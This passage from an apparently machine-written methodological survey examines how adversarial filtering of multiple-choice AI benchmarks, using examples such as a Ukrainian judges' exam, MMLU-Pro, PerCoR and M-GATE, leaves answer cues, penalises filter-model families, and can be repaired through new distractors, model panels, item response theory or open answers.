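| Haiku 4.5 (filter model) | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 | 80.0 |

Eighteen models were not used in the filtering. The first four in the table exceed their position habit by a large margin, and the other fourteen are within about three points of theirs.

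The gate found real cues. Eleven of the twelve outside models that answered the deleted items scored between 51.8% and 78.9% without seeing the question, so other models could also guess most of the items that Haiku could. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always answers A.

The effect of filtering depends on the model. Weighting the two groups of items by their share of the exam gives GPT-5.6 an options-only score of about 60% on the full set, so filtering removed only about a quarter of its above-chance success. The same calculation gives Sonnet 4.6 about 45%, so filtering removed about two-thirds of its above-chance success, and it removed all of Nova Pro's.

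Filtering also made the exam harder for models that could see the question. In the first group of thirteen models, twelve scored 10 to 28 points lower on the kept items than on the deleted ones. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, scored 74.0% on the kept items and 90.5% on the deleted ones. The exception was GPT-5.6, which scored about 96% on both. The deleted items may have been easier because of their cues, or because they covered well-known law. If they were easier because the law was well known, the gate removed legitimate easy questions, as AFLite seems to have done with SNLI.

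### Other explanations for the high scores

The exam and its keys have been public since July 2024, so newer models may have memorised parts of it. To test for this, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it word for word, which knowing the law would not help them do. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the distractor almost exactly on 8.6% of the items tested and GPT-5.4 on 6.4%, so both had probably seen some of the exam. But they were no more likely to guess the key on those items than on others. The comparison is imprecise, and the advantage could be as large as 14 points. Even that, on 8.6% of items, would add only about one point to Gemini's score, compared with its excess of 24. However, a model may remember a key without remembering the distractors, so the test can't rule out memorisation completely.

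Replacing the letters A to D with Cyrillic letters or digits also made little difference, changing no score by more than 2.7 points. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step raised its score from 73.8% to 80.5% when it was given the question. With only the options, its score rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be random variation. DeepSeek R1 wrote long chains of reasoning and still scored close to chance.

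A model's general ability predicted its guessing better than its reasoning ability did. Across eleven models, the options-only score on kept items correlated at 0.81 with accuracy on the deleted items shown in full, although the two models with a large excess account for much of this correlation. Ovcharov conjectures from this that a filter built with today's models will fail against later ones.

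Another benchmark supports the conjecture. For *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) revised a set of college-level questions about images. Four text-only models from different developers tried each question ten times without its image, and the team deleted any question that at least three of them got right more than half the time. Text-only models could still guess some of the remaining questions, so the team also raised the number of options from four to ten. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) later gave most of these questions to nine newer models without the images. The models scored between 21.6% and 33.0%, where chance is 10%. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 51.3% with the images, so it could get more than half of its above-chance accuracy without them.

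Eltahir and colleagues got a similar result with their own filter for QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. They deleted a question if at least two of three Google models answered it correctly without the passage. This removed 49.7% of the questions, while pure guessing would explain removing at most 15.6%. Qwen3-8B, a small model from another developer, still scored 33% on the remaining questions without the passage, where chance is 25%.

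### Scores below chance

Options that contain no information should produce a score of about 25%, so Haiku's 20.4% on the kept items is not an especially clean result. A score reliably below 25% means the model's choice is evidence against the option it picks.

The gate creates this pattern because it removes items that Haiku gets right too often but never items that it gets wrong too often. Haiku failed all eight tries on 3,517 items, about 2,300 more than expected by chance. It must have consistently preferred a distractor on many of them, and all 3,517 were eligible to stay.

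A test-taker who knows this can rule out the filter model's choice and guess among the rest. If the filter model scores *s* on a test with *k* options, the expected accuracy of this strategy is:

(1 − s) / (k − 1)

Guessing at random among the three options Haiku did not choose would score (1 − 0.204)/3, or 26.5%, a tiny gain over the 25% expected by chance. With only two options, the same strategy scores as far above chance as the filter model scores below it, so reversing the choices of a model that scores 20% gives a score of 80%.

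Ovcharov encountered a larger version of the problem when rewriting distractors instead of deleting items. If wrong options stand out because they are implausible law, replacing them with real law should help. Ovcharov therefore used correct answers to other items from the same legal field, matched for length and answer type. On 197 items, Sonnet 4.6's score when shown only the options fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, while its score with the question included fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

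The paper says the rewritten set is as exploitable as the original. That is an exaggeration for the simple strategy of ruling out one option, which would score 27.7%, far less than the 38.6% Sonnet got directly from the original options. A cleverer strategy might score higher. When the replacements were chosen for their similarity to the question, the three distractors resembled one another, and a test-taker could learn to look for the option that differed. Choosing them for their similarity to the correct answer reversed the pattern, and no rule that Ovcharov tried brought the score to the chance level of 25%.

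### Traces of the filter model in the kept items

If the gate keeps items on which Haiku picks a distractor, models that tend to pick the same options should also do badly on them. Ten of the twelve outside models chose the same option as Haiku between 42% and 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from unrelated choices. The more often a model's choices matched Haiku's, the more its options-only score dropped from the deleted items to the kept ones (correlation 0.89).

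This correlation depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely agrees with Haiku because its answers hardly depend on the options. Without it the correlation is 0.58, and with eleven models a value that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Ovcharov therefore presents the pattern as something to test further. Some of the correlation is also built in, because a model that agreed with Haiku on every item would have exactly Haiku's scores, including the 60-point fall from 80.0% to 20.4%.

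A model's developer was a poor guide to whether the filter affected it. Sonnet 4.6 comes from the same company as Haiku but agreed with it on 42.3% of items, less than Mistral's Pixtral Large (52.9%) or Amazon's Nova Pro (50.4%). In the experiments on ART and MultiNLI, the models that lost most shared a pretrained base with the filter. Measuring models' agreement with a filter is probably a better way to predict which ones it will penalise than looking at who developed them.

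### Why LEXam's options give nothing away

LEXam is a law benchmark drawn from exams at the University of Zurich. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on its 1,655 four-option items when they saw only the options. With the question, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%. The options-only scores are just far enough below the 25% expected by chance to be statistically detectable, but ruling out the model's choice and guessing at random among the other three options would score only 25.7%.

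These low scores follow from how Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built the items in *LEXam*. They split the original exam questions into stems, which give the context, and separate true or false statements. Each new item lists two to five statements, and its options are combinations such as "i and iii". One combination is correct, and a program draws the distractors at random from the incorrect ones. No option in the four-option set is longer than 33 characters, and none contains a legal claim.

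As with WinoGrande, a chance-level score from such options doesn't rule out cues in the rest of the item. A builder could move the four statements about children's transactions into the question, number them, and offer "i", "ii", "iii" and "iv" as options. A model shown only the options would then score at chance, but a model shown the statements could still pick out the real law without reading what the question asks. A fair test of such items would hide what the question asks and leave the statements visible. LEXam's items are less vulnerable than this example, since judging whether each statement is true is much of what they are meant to test.

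### SMART filtering

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, use deletion for a broader purpose, which is to make old benchmarks smaller and more informative. Their method, published at a conference in 2025, removes three kinds of item:

- easy items, which the filter models all answer correctly with high confidence;
- items they call contaminated, which seven models can answer from the options alone;
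- near-duplicates, which they find by converting items into embeddings and measuring the distances between them.

The second step probably removes both memorised items and items with cues to the answer, so the label "contaminated" doesn't fit all of them. A model that answers correctly without the question may have seen the item in training, but the Ukrainian exam shows that it can also recognise a plausible answer.

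On ARC, MMLU and CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge), SMART filtering removed 48% of the items on average. The ranking of models stayed nearly the same, and scores correlated more closely with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. These results suggest that the deleted items did little to distinguish models, and that testers can spend less by leaving them out.

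If models rank the same after filtering, that is only weak evidence that the remaining items are better, because deleting items that every model gets right can't change the models' order. Suppose two models get 900 and 850 of 1,000 items right, and a builder deletes 480 that both answered correctly. Their scores fall from 90% and 85% to 80.8% and 71.2%. The gap nearly doubles, even though the first model still has just 50 more correct answers than the second.

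Such deletion also raises the share of items with wrong answer keys, a risk that Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The same risk applies to *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026), which deletes 30.0% of the 386,324 items in 43 benchmarks because every model solves them or models can answer them without the image. It keeps the items that every model gets wrong, on the grounds that later models may solve them, but some of those items probably have wrong keys.

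### When to delete, and what to report

Deletion works best when the cues come from a pattern in how the builders made the items. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found such patterns in VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos. For example, more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". To measure how much a model could learn from these patterns, they trained a text-only model on four-fifths of the test questions, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every question. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench but not at all on MMMU, the benchmark that MMMU-Pro revised. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably by using general knowledge.

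They then deleted questions from both benchmarks and compared the results with random deletion. On VSI-Bench, they used hand-written rules about the answers to remove 54% of the questions. A model fine-tuned on similar questions had scored 57.1% with the video and 44.7% without it, a gap of 12.4 points. The deletion widened the gap to 16.7 points, while deleting the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. On MMMU, removing the 100 most suspicious questions changed the gap between scores with and without the images by less than a point, well within the range that random deletion produced.

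The comparison with random deletion takes little compute, and a builder should publish it with any filtered benchmark. The options-only scores should come from the strongest available models not used in the filtering, and the builder should report each model's tendency to favor certain answer positions. Scores with the question present should cover both the deleted and the kept items, so that readers can see how much harder the filter made the test and for which models.

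Deleting items can also change what a benchmark covers. The gate kept 74.3% of the Ukrainian exam's administrative-law items but only 61.4% of those on general legal knowledge. The VSI-Bench rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the filtered set as a separate benchmark, so that nobody would compare its scores with the old ones. They had not repeated their training test on the remaining questions, though they advise doing so before releasing any filtered set, because removing one pattern of answers can create another.

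## Other repairs: new distractors, several filter models, human checks and open answers

Deleting guessable items shrinks a benchmark and can remove sound questions along with the bad ones. Builders can instead write new wrong answers, filter with several models, have people check what the filter kept, or stop showing answer choices. Each repair reduces some distortions, but several add new faults.

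### Distractors written by a model

*MMLU-Pro* (2024) describes a harder version of MMLU. The builders filtered the original questions with eight small models, added questions from other sources, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra distractors to raise the number of options from four to ten. Because GPT-4-Turbo can write a distractor that is correct, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro re-examine all the options. In the final version, 83% of the questions have ten options.

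Balepur and colleagues ran their BenchMarker audit on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The average accuracy of ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, but the share of items with an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a distractor that is also correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the key is "zero" and one of the distractors is "does not change". Models split between these equivalent answers, which lowers their scores without testing any more physics.

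Fewer lucky guesses explain only about 4 points of the 16-point drop. A model that answers 72% of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest would score 79% with four options and about 75% with ten. The other 12 points could come from harder questions, better distractors or second correct answers, and the audit doesn't separate these.

GPT-4-Turbo's distractors may be no worse individually than the originals, and the main problem may be that adding more of them creates more chances for error. If 10% of four-option items have at least one correct distractor, and such faults occur independently, then using nine distractors of the same quality instead of three would produce a fault in 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of items. The audit found 22%. The same calculation predicts implausible distractors in 20% of items, and the audit found 17%.

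The new distractors also seem to differ from the keys in ways a model can learn. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the key from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. BenchMarker, which prompts its models instead of training them, flagged shortcuts in 12% of the items in both versions. The results are compatible because fine-tuning can reveal cues that prompting does not.

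Fine-tuning also exposed a problem in GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag that Chizhov and colleagues released. The fine-tuned options-only model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag, so a model trained to answer without the question finds the cleaned version easier. The cleaning did reduce the share of items in which BenchMarker found more than one correct answer, from 18% to 4%. But the share with grammatical mismatches between the question and the options rose from 68% to 79%.

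Models don't reliably repair faulty items either. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to rewrite TruthfulQA items, giving them the writing errors that BenchMarker had found in each. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items contained a new error.

Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, trained Llama models to imitate the distractors in existing exams. The method uses no filter model, so it doesn't select items for one model's mistakes. When Byun and Choi replaced all of MMLU's distractors, the scores of 21 models fell by about 5 points on average and their ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.99). Models from the generator's own family did not do unusually well or badly. Without solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 6.1 points, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct lost 5.9 and the instruction-tuned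 Gemma 2 9B lost 6.6.

The rank correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the models' scores on the original test ranged from about 24% to 80%, and almost any reasonable test would rank such different models in roughly the same order. It also can't show whether the new options contain cues. D-GEN has trouble when the key is "all of these", because the other options must then be true and the generator sometimes writes false ones, which makes the key wrong.

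### Choosing human-written distractors by similarity

*PerCoR*, a Persian benchmark in which the solver picks how a sentence continues, avoids machine-written text by using the real endings of other sentences as distractors. Its selection method, DRESS-AF, uses embeddings to measure how similar two texts are. For a sentence beginning xᵢ, its true ending yᵢ and the two joined together as zᵢ, the ending yⱼ of another sentence gets the score:

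s(i, j) = α cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) + β cos(yᵢ, yⱼ) + (1 − α − β) cos(zᵢ, yⱼ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The method ranks the other endings by this score and draws three distractors at random from the top 20. The adversarial part is the choice of α and β. The builders tried 30 pairs of values, built a trial test with each, and kept the pair whose test gave GPT-4o-mini its lowest score.

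They also used the method to make an easier and a harder version of HellaSwag with new distractors. The table shows human accuracy on 200 items from each version and how far the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B fell.

| Version | Source of distractors | Human accuracy (%) | Fall in model scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Machine-written endings | 90 | – |
| Easier | Real endings ranked 4 to 23 | 89.5 | 5–7 |
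| Harder | Real endings ranked 1 to 10 | 83 | 14–16 |

*PerCoR* interprets the larger drop in models' scores as a sign that they had been exploiting the style of the machine-written endings. This is reasonable for the easier version, where people did about as well as before. In the harder version, people's scores fell too, by 7 points, so up to half of the models' loss may come from distractors that are hard for anyone to reject, including some that are acceptable answers. That 7-point drop is uncertain, with a standard error of about 3.4 points at 200 items per version.

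DRESS-AF largely avoids depending on the filter model. In SWAG and ART, the filter scored every option, so misreading one phrase could lead it to keep a distractor. In DRESS-AF, GPT-4o-mini is used only to set two numbers for the whole benchmark, which can't encode thousands of individual mistakes. Gemma wasn't used in the tuning, but its score fell about as much as GPT-4o-mini's. That is consistent with this explanation, though one outside model is weak evidence.

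Some of the dependence moves to the embedding model, which determines which endings count as similar. Ovcharov found with the Ukrainian judges' exam that distractors chosen to resemble the correct answer can also give it away, because the correct answer becomes the option most like the others. An options-only test with a fine-tuned model would show whether PerCoR has this problem. *PerCoR* acknowledges that the method ensures difficulty but not quality, and that people may still have to discard ambiguous items.

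### Filtering with several models

A builder can also average the margins of several filter models, so that no single model's quirks decide what stays. Suppose, as before, that difficulty and quirks each have a variance of 4 and key faults have a variance of 1. If five models have independent quirks, the variance of their average quirk is 4/5, or 0.8, while the other two variances stay the same. For an item whose total is 3 points above average, the expected contributions are:

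| Part of the total | One filter model | Five filter models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra difficulty | 1.33 | 2.07 |
| Extra quirk, for each filter model | 1.33 | 0.41 |
| Extra key fault | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Using five filter models replaces one family's large penalty with a small penalty for each of five families, while families outside the panel still have none. The average across the filter models also reflects more real difficulty, but it reflects more faults in the answer key too, because every model loses marks when the key is wrong and averaging can't cancel that. Averaging also can't cancel mistakes that the models share, which are common according to the work by Kim and colleagues on correlated errors.

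*ArenaBencher* (2025) applies this idea when rewriting benchmark questions. It averages the results of several sampled models on each candidate question and keeps the candidates with the worst average results. It also rotates the models so that each is used about equally often.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested how much of the family penalty remains. In their benchmark, models classify sentences in 30 languages as containing an error or not, so there are no distractors. Linguists wrote the sentences while an app showed them which of five models misclassified each one, and a sentence qualified only if at least two did. From the qualifying sentences that passed review, the team mostly chose those that the most models had misclassified. They left developers' flagship models out of the five to avoid fitting the test to the weaknesses of the models that would lead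 the rankings.

To measure the penalty for a family, Burkert and colleagues kept only the sentences that had fooled at least two of the *other* four panel models, and scored every model again. Such a subset tends to be easier for all models, so they compared the family's gain with the other models' gains. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing.

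| Family | Panel member | Extra gain for the family (MCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.07 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.07 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.02 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | −0.01 |

If a model makes both kinds of error equally often, an MCC difference of 0.07 to 0.11 corresponds to roughly 4 to 6 percentage points of accuracy, which is substantial when the best model's MCC is only 0.36. Grok 4.1 Fast was not among the scored models, so xAI's penalty applied only to the related models Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. Using a panel of five therefore did not remove the family penalty, which affected some families much more than others. Comparisons between Grok and Claude models on this test need to account for the penalty, since no Claude model was on the panel.

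The check is limited because it reuses the finished set of sentences, and the linguists would have written different ones if they had been watching other models. An easier subset may also help stronger and weaker models by different amounts, regardless of their family.

Burkert and colleagues also tested five model configurations on 541 valid sentences that had not made it into the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 on these, compared with 0.18 on the benchmark, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.68, compared with −0.16. The models can detect ordinary errors, which the benchmark scores alone don't show. The set included only sentences that had fooled at most one panel model, which selects for easy ones, although the team describes it as free of adversarial selection. A random sample of all the valid sentences would be a fairer control.

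On the benchmark sentences that four or five panel models had got wrong, the median MCC was −0.35, so models tended to choose the answer counted as wrong. The models may share a weakness, or some of the answer keys may be wrong, and adding more models to the panel would not show which. Burkert and colleagues therefore had two other linguists review each sentence without seeing which models had got it wrong, and excluded it if either linguist objected. This removed about 17% of the candidates.

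### Human checks and item response theory

Human checks can catch bad answer keys, but the share of people who answer an item correctly doesn't show why it is hard. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) use the example of a question asking for the capital of Georgia, which could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. About as many people might answer it correctly as would answer a question asking who founded Tbilisi, but only the second question separates people who know more from people who know less.

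Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, models this difference. It estimates a skill β for each test-taker, and a difficulty θ and a discriminability γ for each item, from everyone's answers together. In the version that Sung and colleagues use, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

A test-taker whose skill equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. That chance rises steeply with skill if γ is large and hardly changes with skill if γ is near zero, as we would expect for the ambiguous question about Georgia.

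Their metric, AdvScore, combines three quantities. The first, μ, is the probability that skilled people answer correctly minus the probability that skilled models do, where "skilled" means above the average of each group. The second, δ, measures how much the chances of success differ among the most expert people, which the authors treat as a sign of ambiguity. The third, κ, rewards items that separate strong from weak test-takers, and for this formula it works out as 1 − e^(−γ). The score of an item is:

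AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

One item asks who is president of the country that the second letter in BRICS stands for. A person answered "Putin", while GPT-4 named only the country, "Russia". Sung and colleagues report a μ of 0.19 for this item. As an invented example of the calculation, suppose an item has θ = 0.5 and γ = 1, skilled people have a β of 1, and skilled models have a β of 0. The people then have a 62% chance of answering correctly and the models 38%, so μ is about 0.24. With δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.63, the item scores about 0.36. If the question were vague and γ were only 0.1, the chances would be 51% and 49%, and the score would drop to about 0.03.

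A dataset's score is the average of its items' scores. AdvQA, a set of 182 questions that trivia writers wrote for the study, scored 0.31. Bamboogle, an older set of questions meant to be hard for models, scored −0.21 because the models did better than the people.

AdvScore protects against wrong answer keys, since an item that skilled people also fail has a small or negative μ. It does little about quirks. An item scores highly if several tested models misread a phrase that people read correctly, even when the phrase has nothing to do with the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The discount for disagreement is also small, as a δ of 0.1 lowers the score by only 9%.

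The metric needs answers from many people, including experts, and Sung and colleagues computed it after building their dataset, not during selection. It also depends on people still being able to beat the models. On PerCoR, a majority vote of people scored 89%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 92.2%. Once models are ahead, keeping only the items on which people do better would leave mostly unusual ones.

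Item response theory can also help find wrong keys without asking people to answer every question. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for mislabelled items in the combined answers of a large panel of models. An item is suspicious if, for example, strong models fail it more often than weak ones. Precision among the 100 most suspicious items held steady when the study halved the panel, and fell gradually with fewer models. The method uses an ensemble to repair the keys instead of choosing the hardest items. But strong models can share a mistake, so a person still has to check the flagged items.

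Correcting answer keys seems to have fewer side effects than rewriting options. MMLU-Redux fixes faulty keys and ambiguous items in MMLU. In the BenchMarker audit, average accuracy rose from 79% to 81%, and the rates of shortcuts and writing errors hardly changed.

### Open answers

If the tested model never sees any options, it can't exploit cues in them or be misled by distractors chosen to fool a particular model. Chandak and colleagues studied this approach, which they call answer matching. The tested model gets only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then decides whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer.

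They first tried answer matching on the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check by rule. They measured each grading method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Answer matching reached 0.97 even with a very small matching model, while a multiple-choice version of the same problems reached only 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the tested model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer without seeing the options.

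DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 when it matched answers to a reference, but only 0.72 when it had to judge them without one.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, the team graded 800 model answers by hand for each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (a set of difficult science questions). Recent matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. With answer matching, some models changed places in the rankings, and scores on GPQA-Diamond were more than 20% lower than with multiple choice. Answer matching cost no more overall, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

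The method can't simply replace the options in an existing benchmark, because many multiple-choice questions don't make clear what kind of answer is expected without them. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single correct answer, they lost more than half, and the rest were skewed towards science and mathematics. They didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for instance by giving several answers at once.

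Two distortions remain when the options are hidden. A wrong reference answer still makes a correct response count as wrong, and the human graders would have missed some of these cases because they also compared responses with the reference. Hiding the options also doesn't undo a builder's selection of questions that a filter model failed. Humanity's Last Exam selected questions this way, and most of them already ask for written answers.

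Open answers to abductive tasks are harder to score, because these tasks rarely have a single correct answer. In the ART story about Carl and the flour tortillas, the reference explanation is that the store had only corn tortillas. A model might answer that the store had already closed, or that Carl had left his wallet at home. Both answers explain his frustration, but a matcher should mark them wrong because they don't mean the same as the reference.

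A benchmark builder could accept several reference answers, as Chandak and colleagues recommend for questions with more than one correct answer. ART's pools of plausible hypotheses could supply some of these, but no list will cover every good explanation. Alternatively, a judge could decide without a reference whether an explanation fits both observations, but this is much less reliable. When Chandak and colleagues had strong models judge answers without a reference, more than 80% of the models' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

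Open answers also change what the test measures. ART asks which of two explanations is more plausible, while a free-form version asks for one good explanation. A model could do well with a safe, vague answer, such as that the store did not have what Carl needed, even if it could not compare two specific explanations. For abduction, it therefore makes sense to keep the comparison and improve the options. A builder could show unfiltered pairs of human-written hypotheses, collect many human judgements on each pair, and leave out of the ranking any pairs on which people are evenly split. Free-form explanations could be a separate part of the test, with people checking a sample of the judge's decisions.

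### What a benchmark paper should report

None of these repairs lets a reader judge a filtered benchmark from the final scores alone. A paper that introduces one should report:

- the name and exact version of every filter model, with the rule for keeping items and the rule for stopping, so that readers can tell which tested models are its relatives;
- the source of the candidate pool, including which model wrote any machine-written options and whether people edited them;
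- scores before and after filtering for models from several families, ideally with a second version of the test filtered by an unrelated model;
- scores on a control set that the builders drew at random from the valid items before any filtering, without leaving out the hard ones;
- options-only scores from strong outside models, both prompted and fine-tuned;
- human agreement with the keys on the kept items and on the control set, from people who answered without seeing the key;
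- results for the filter model and its family in a separate part of the table, so that nobody ranks them directly against models that the filter did not target.
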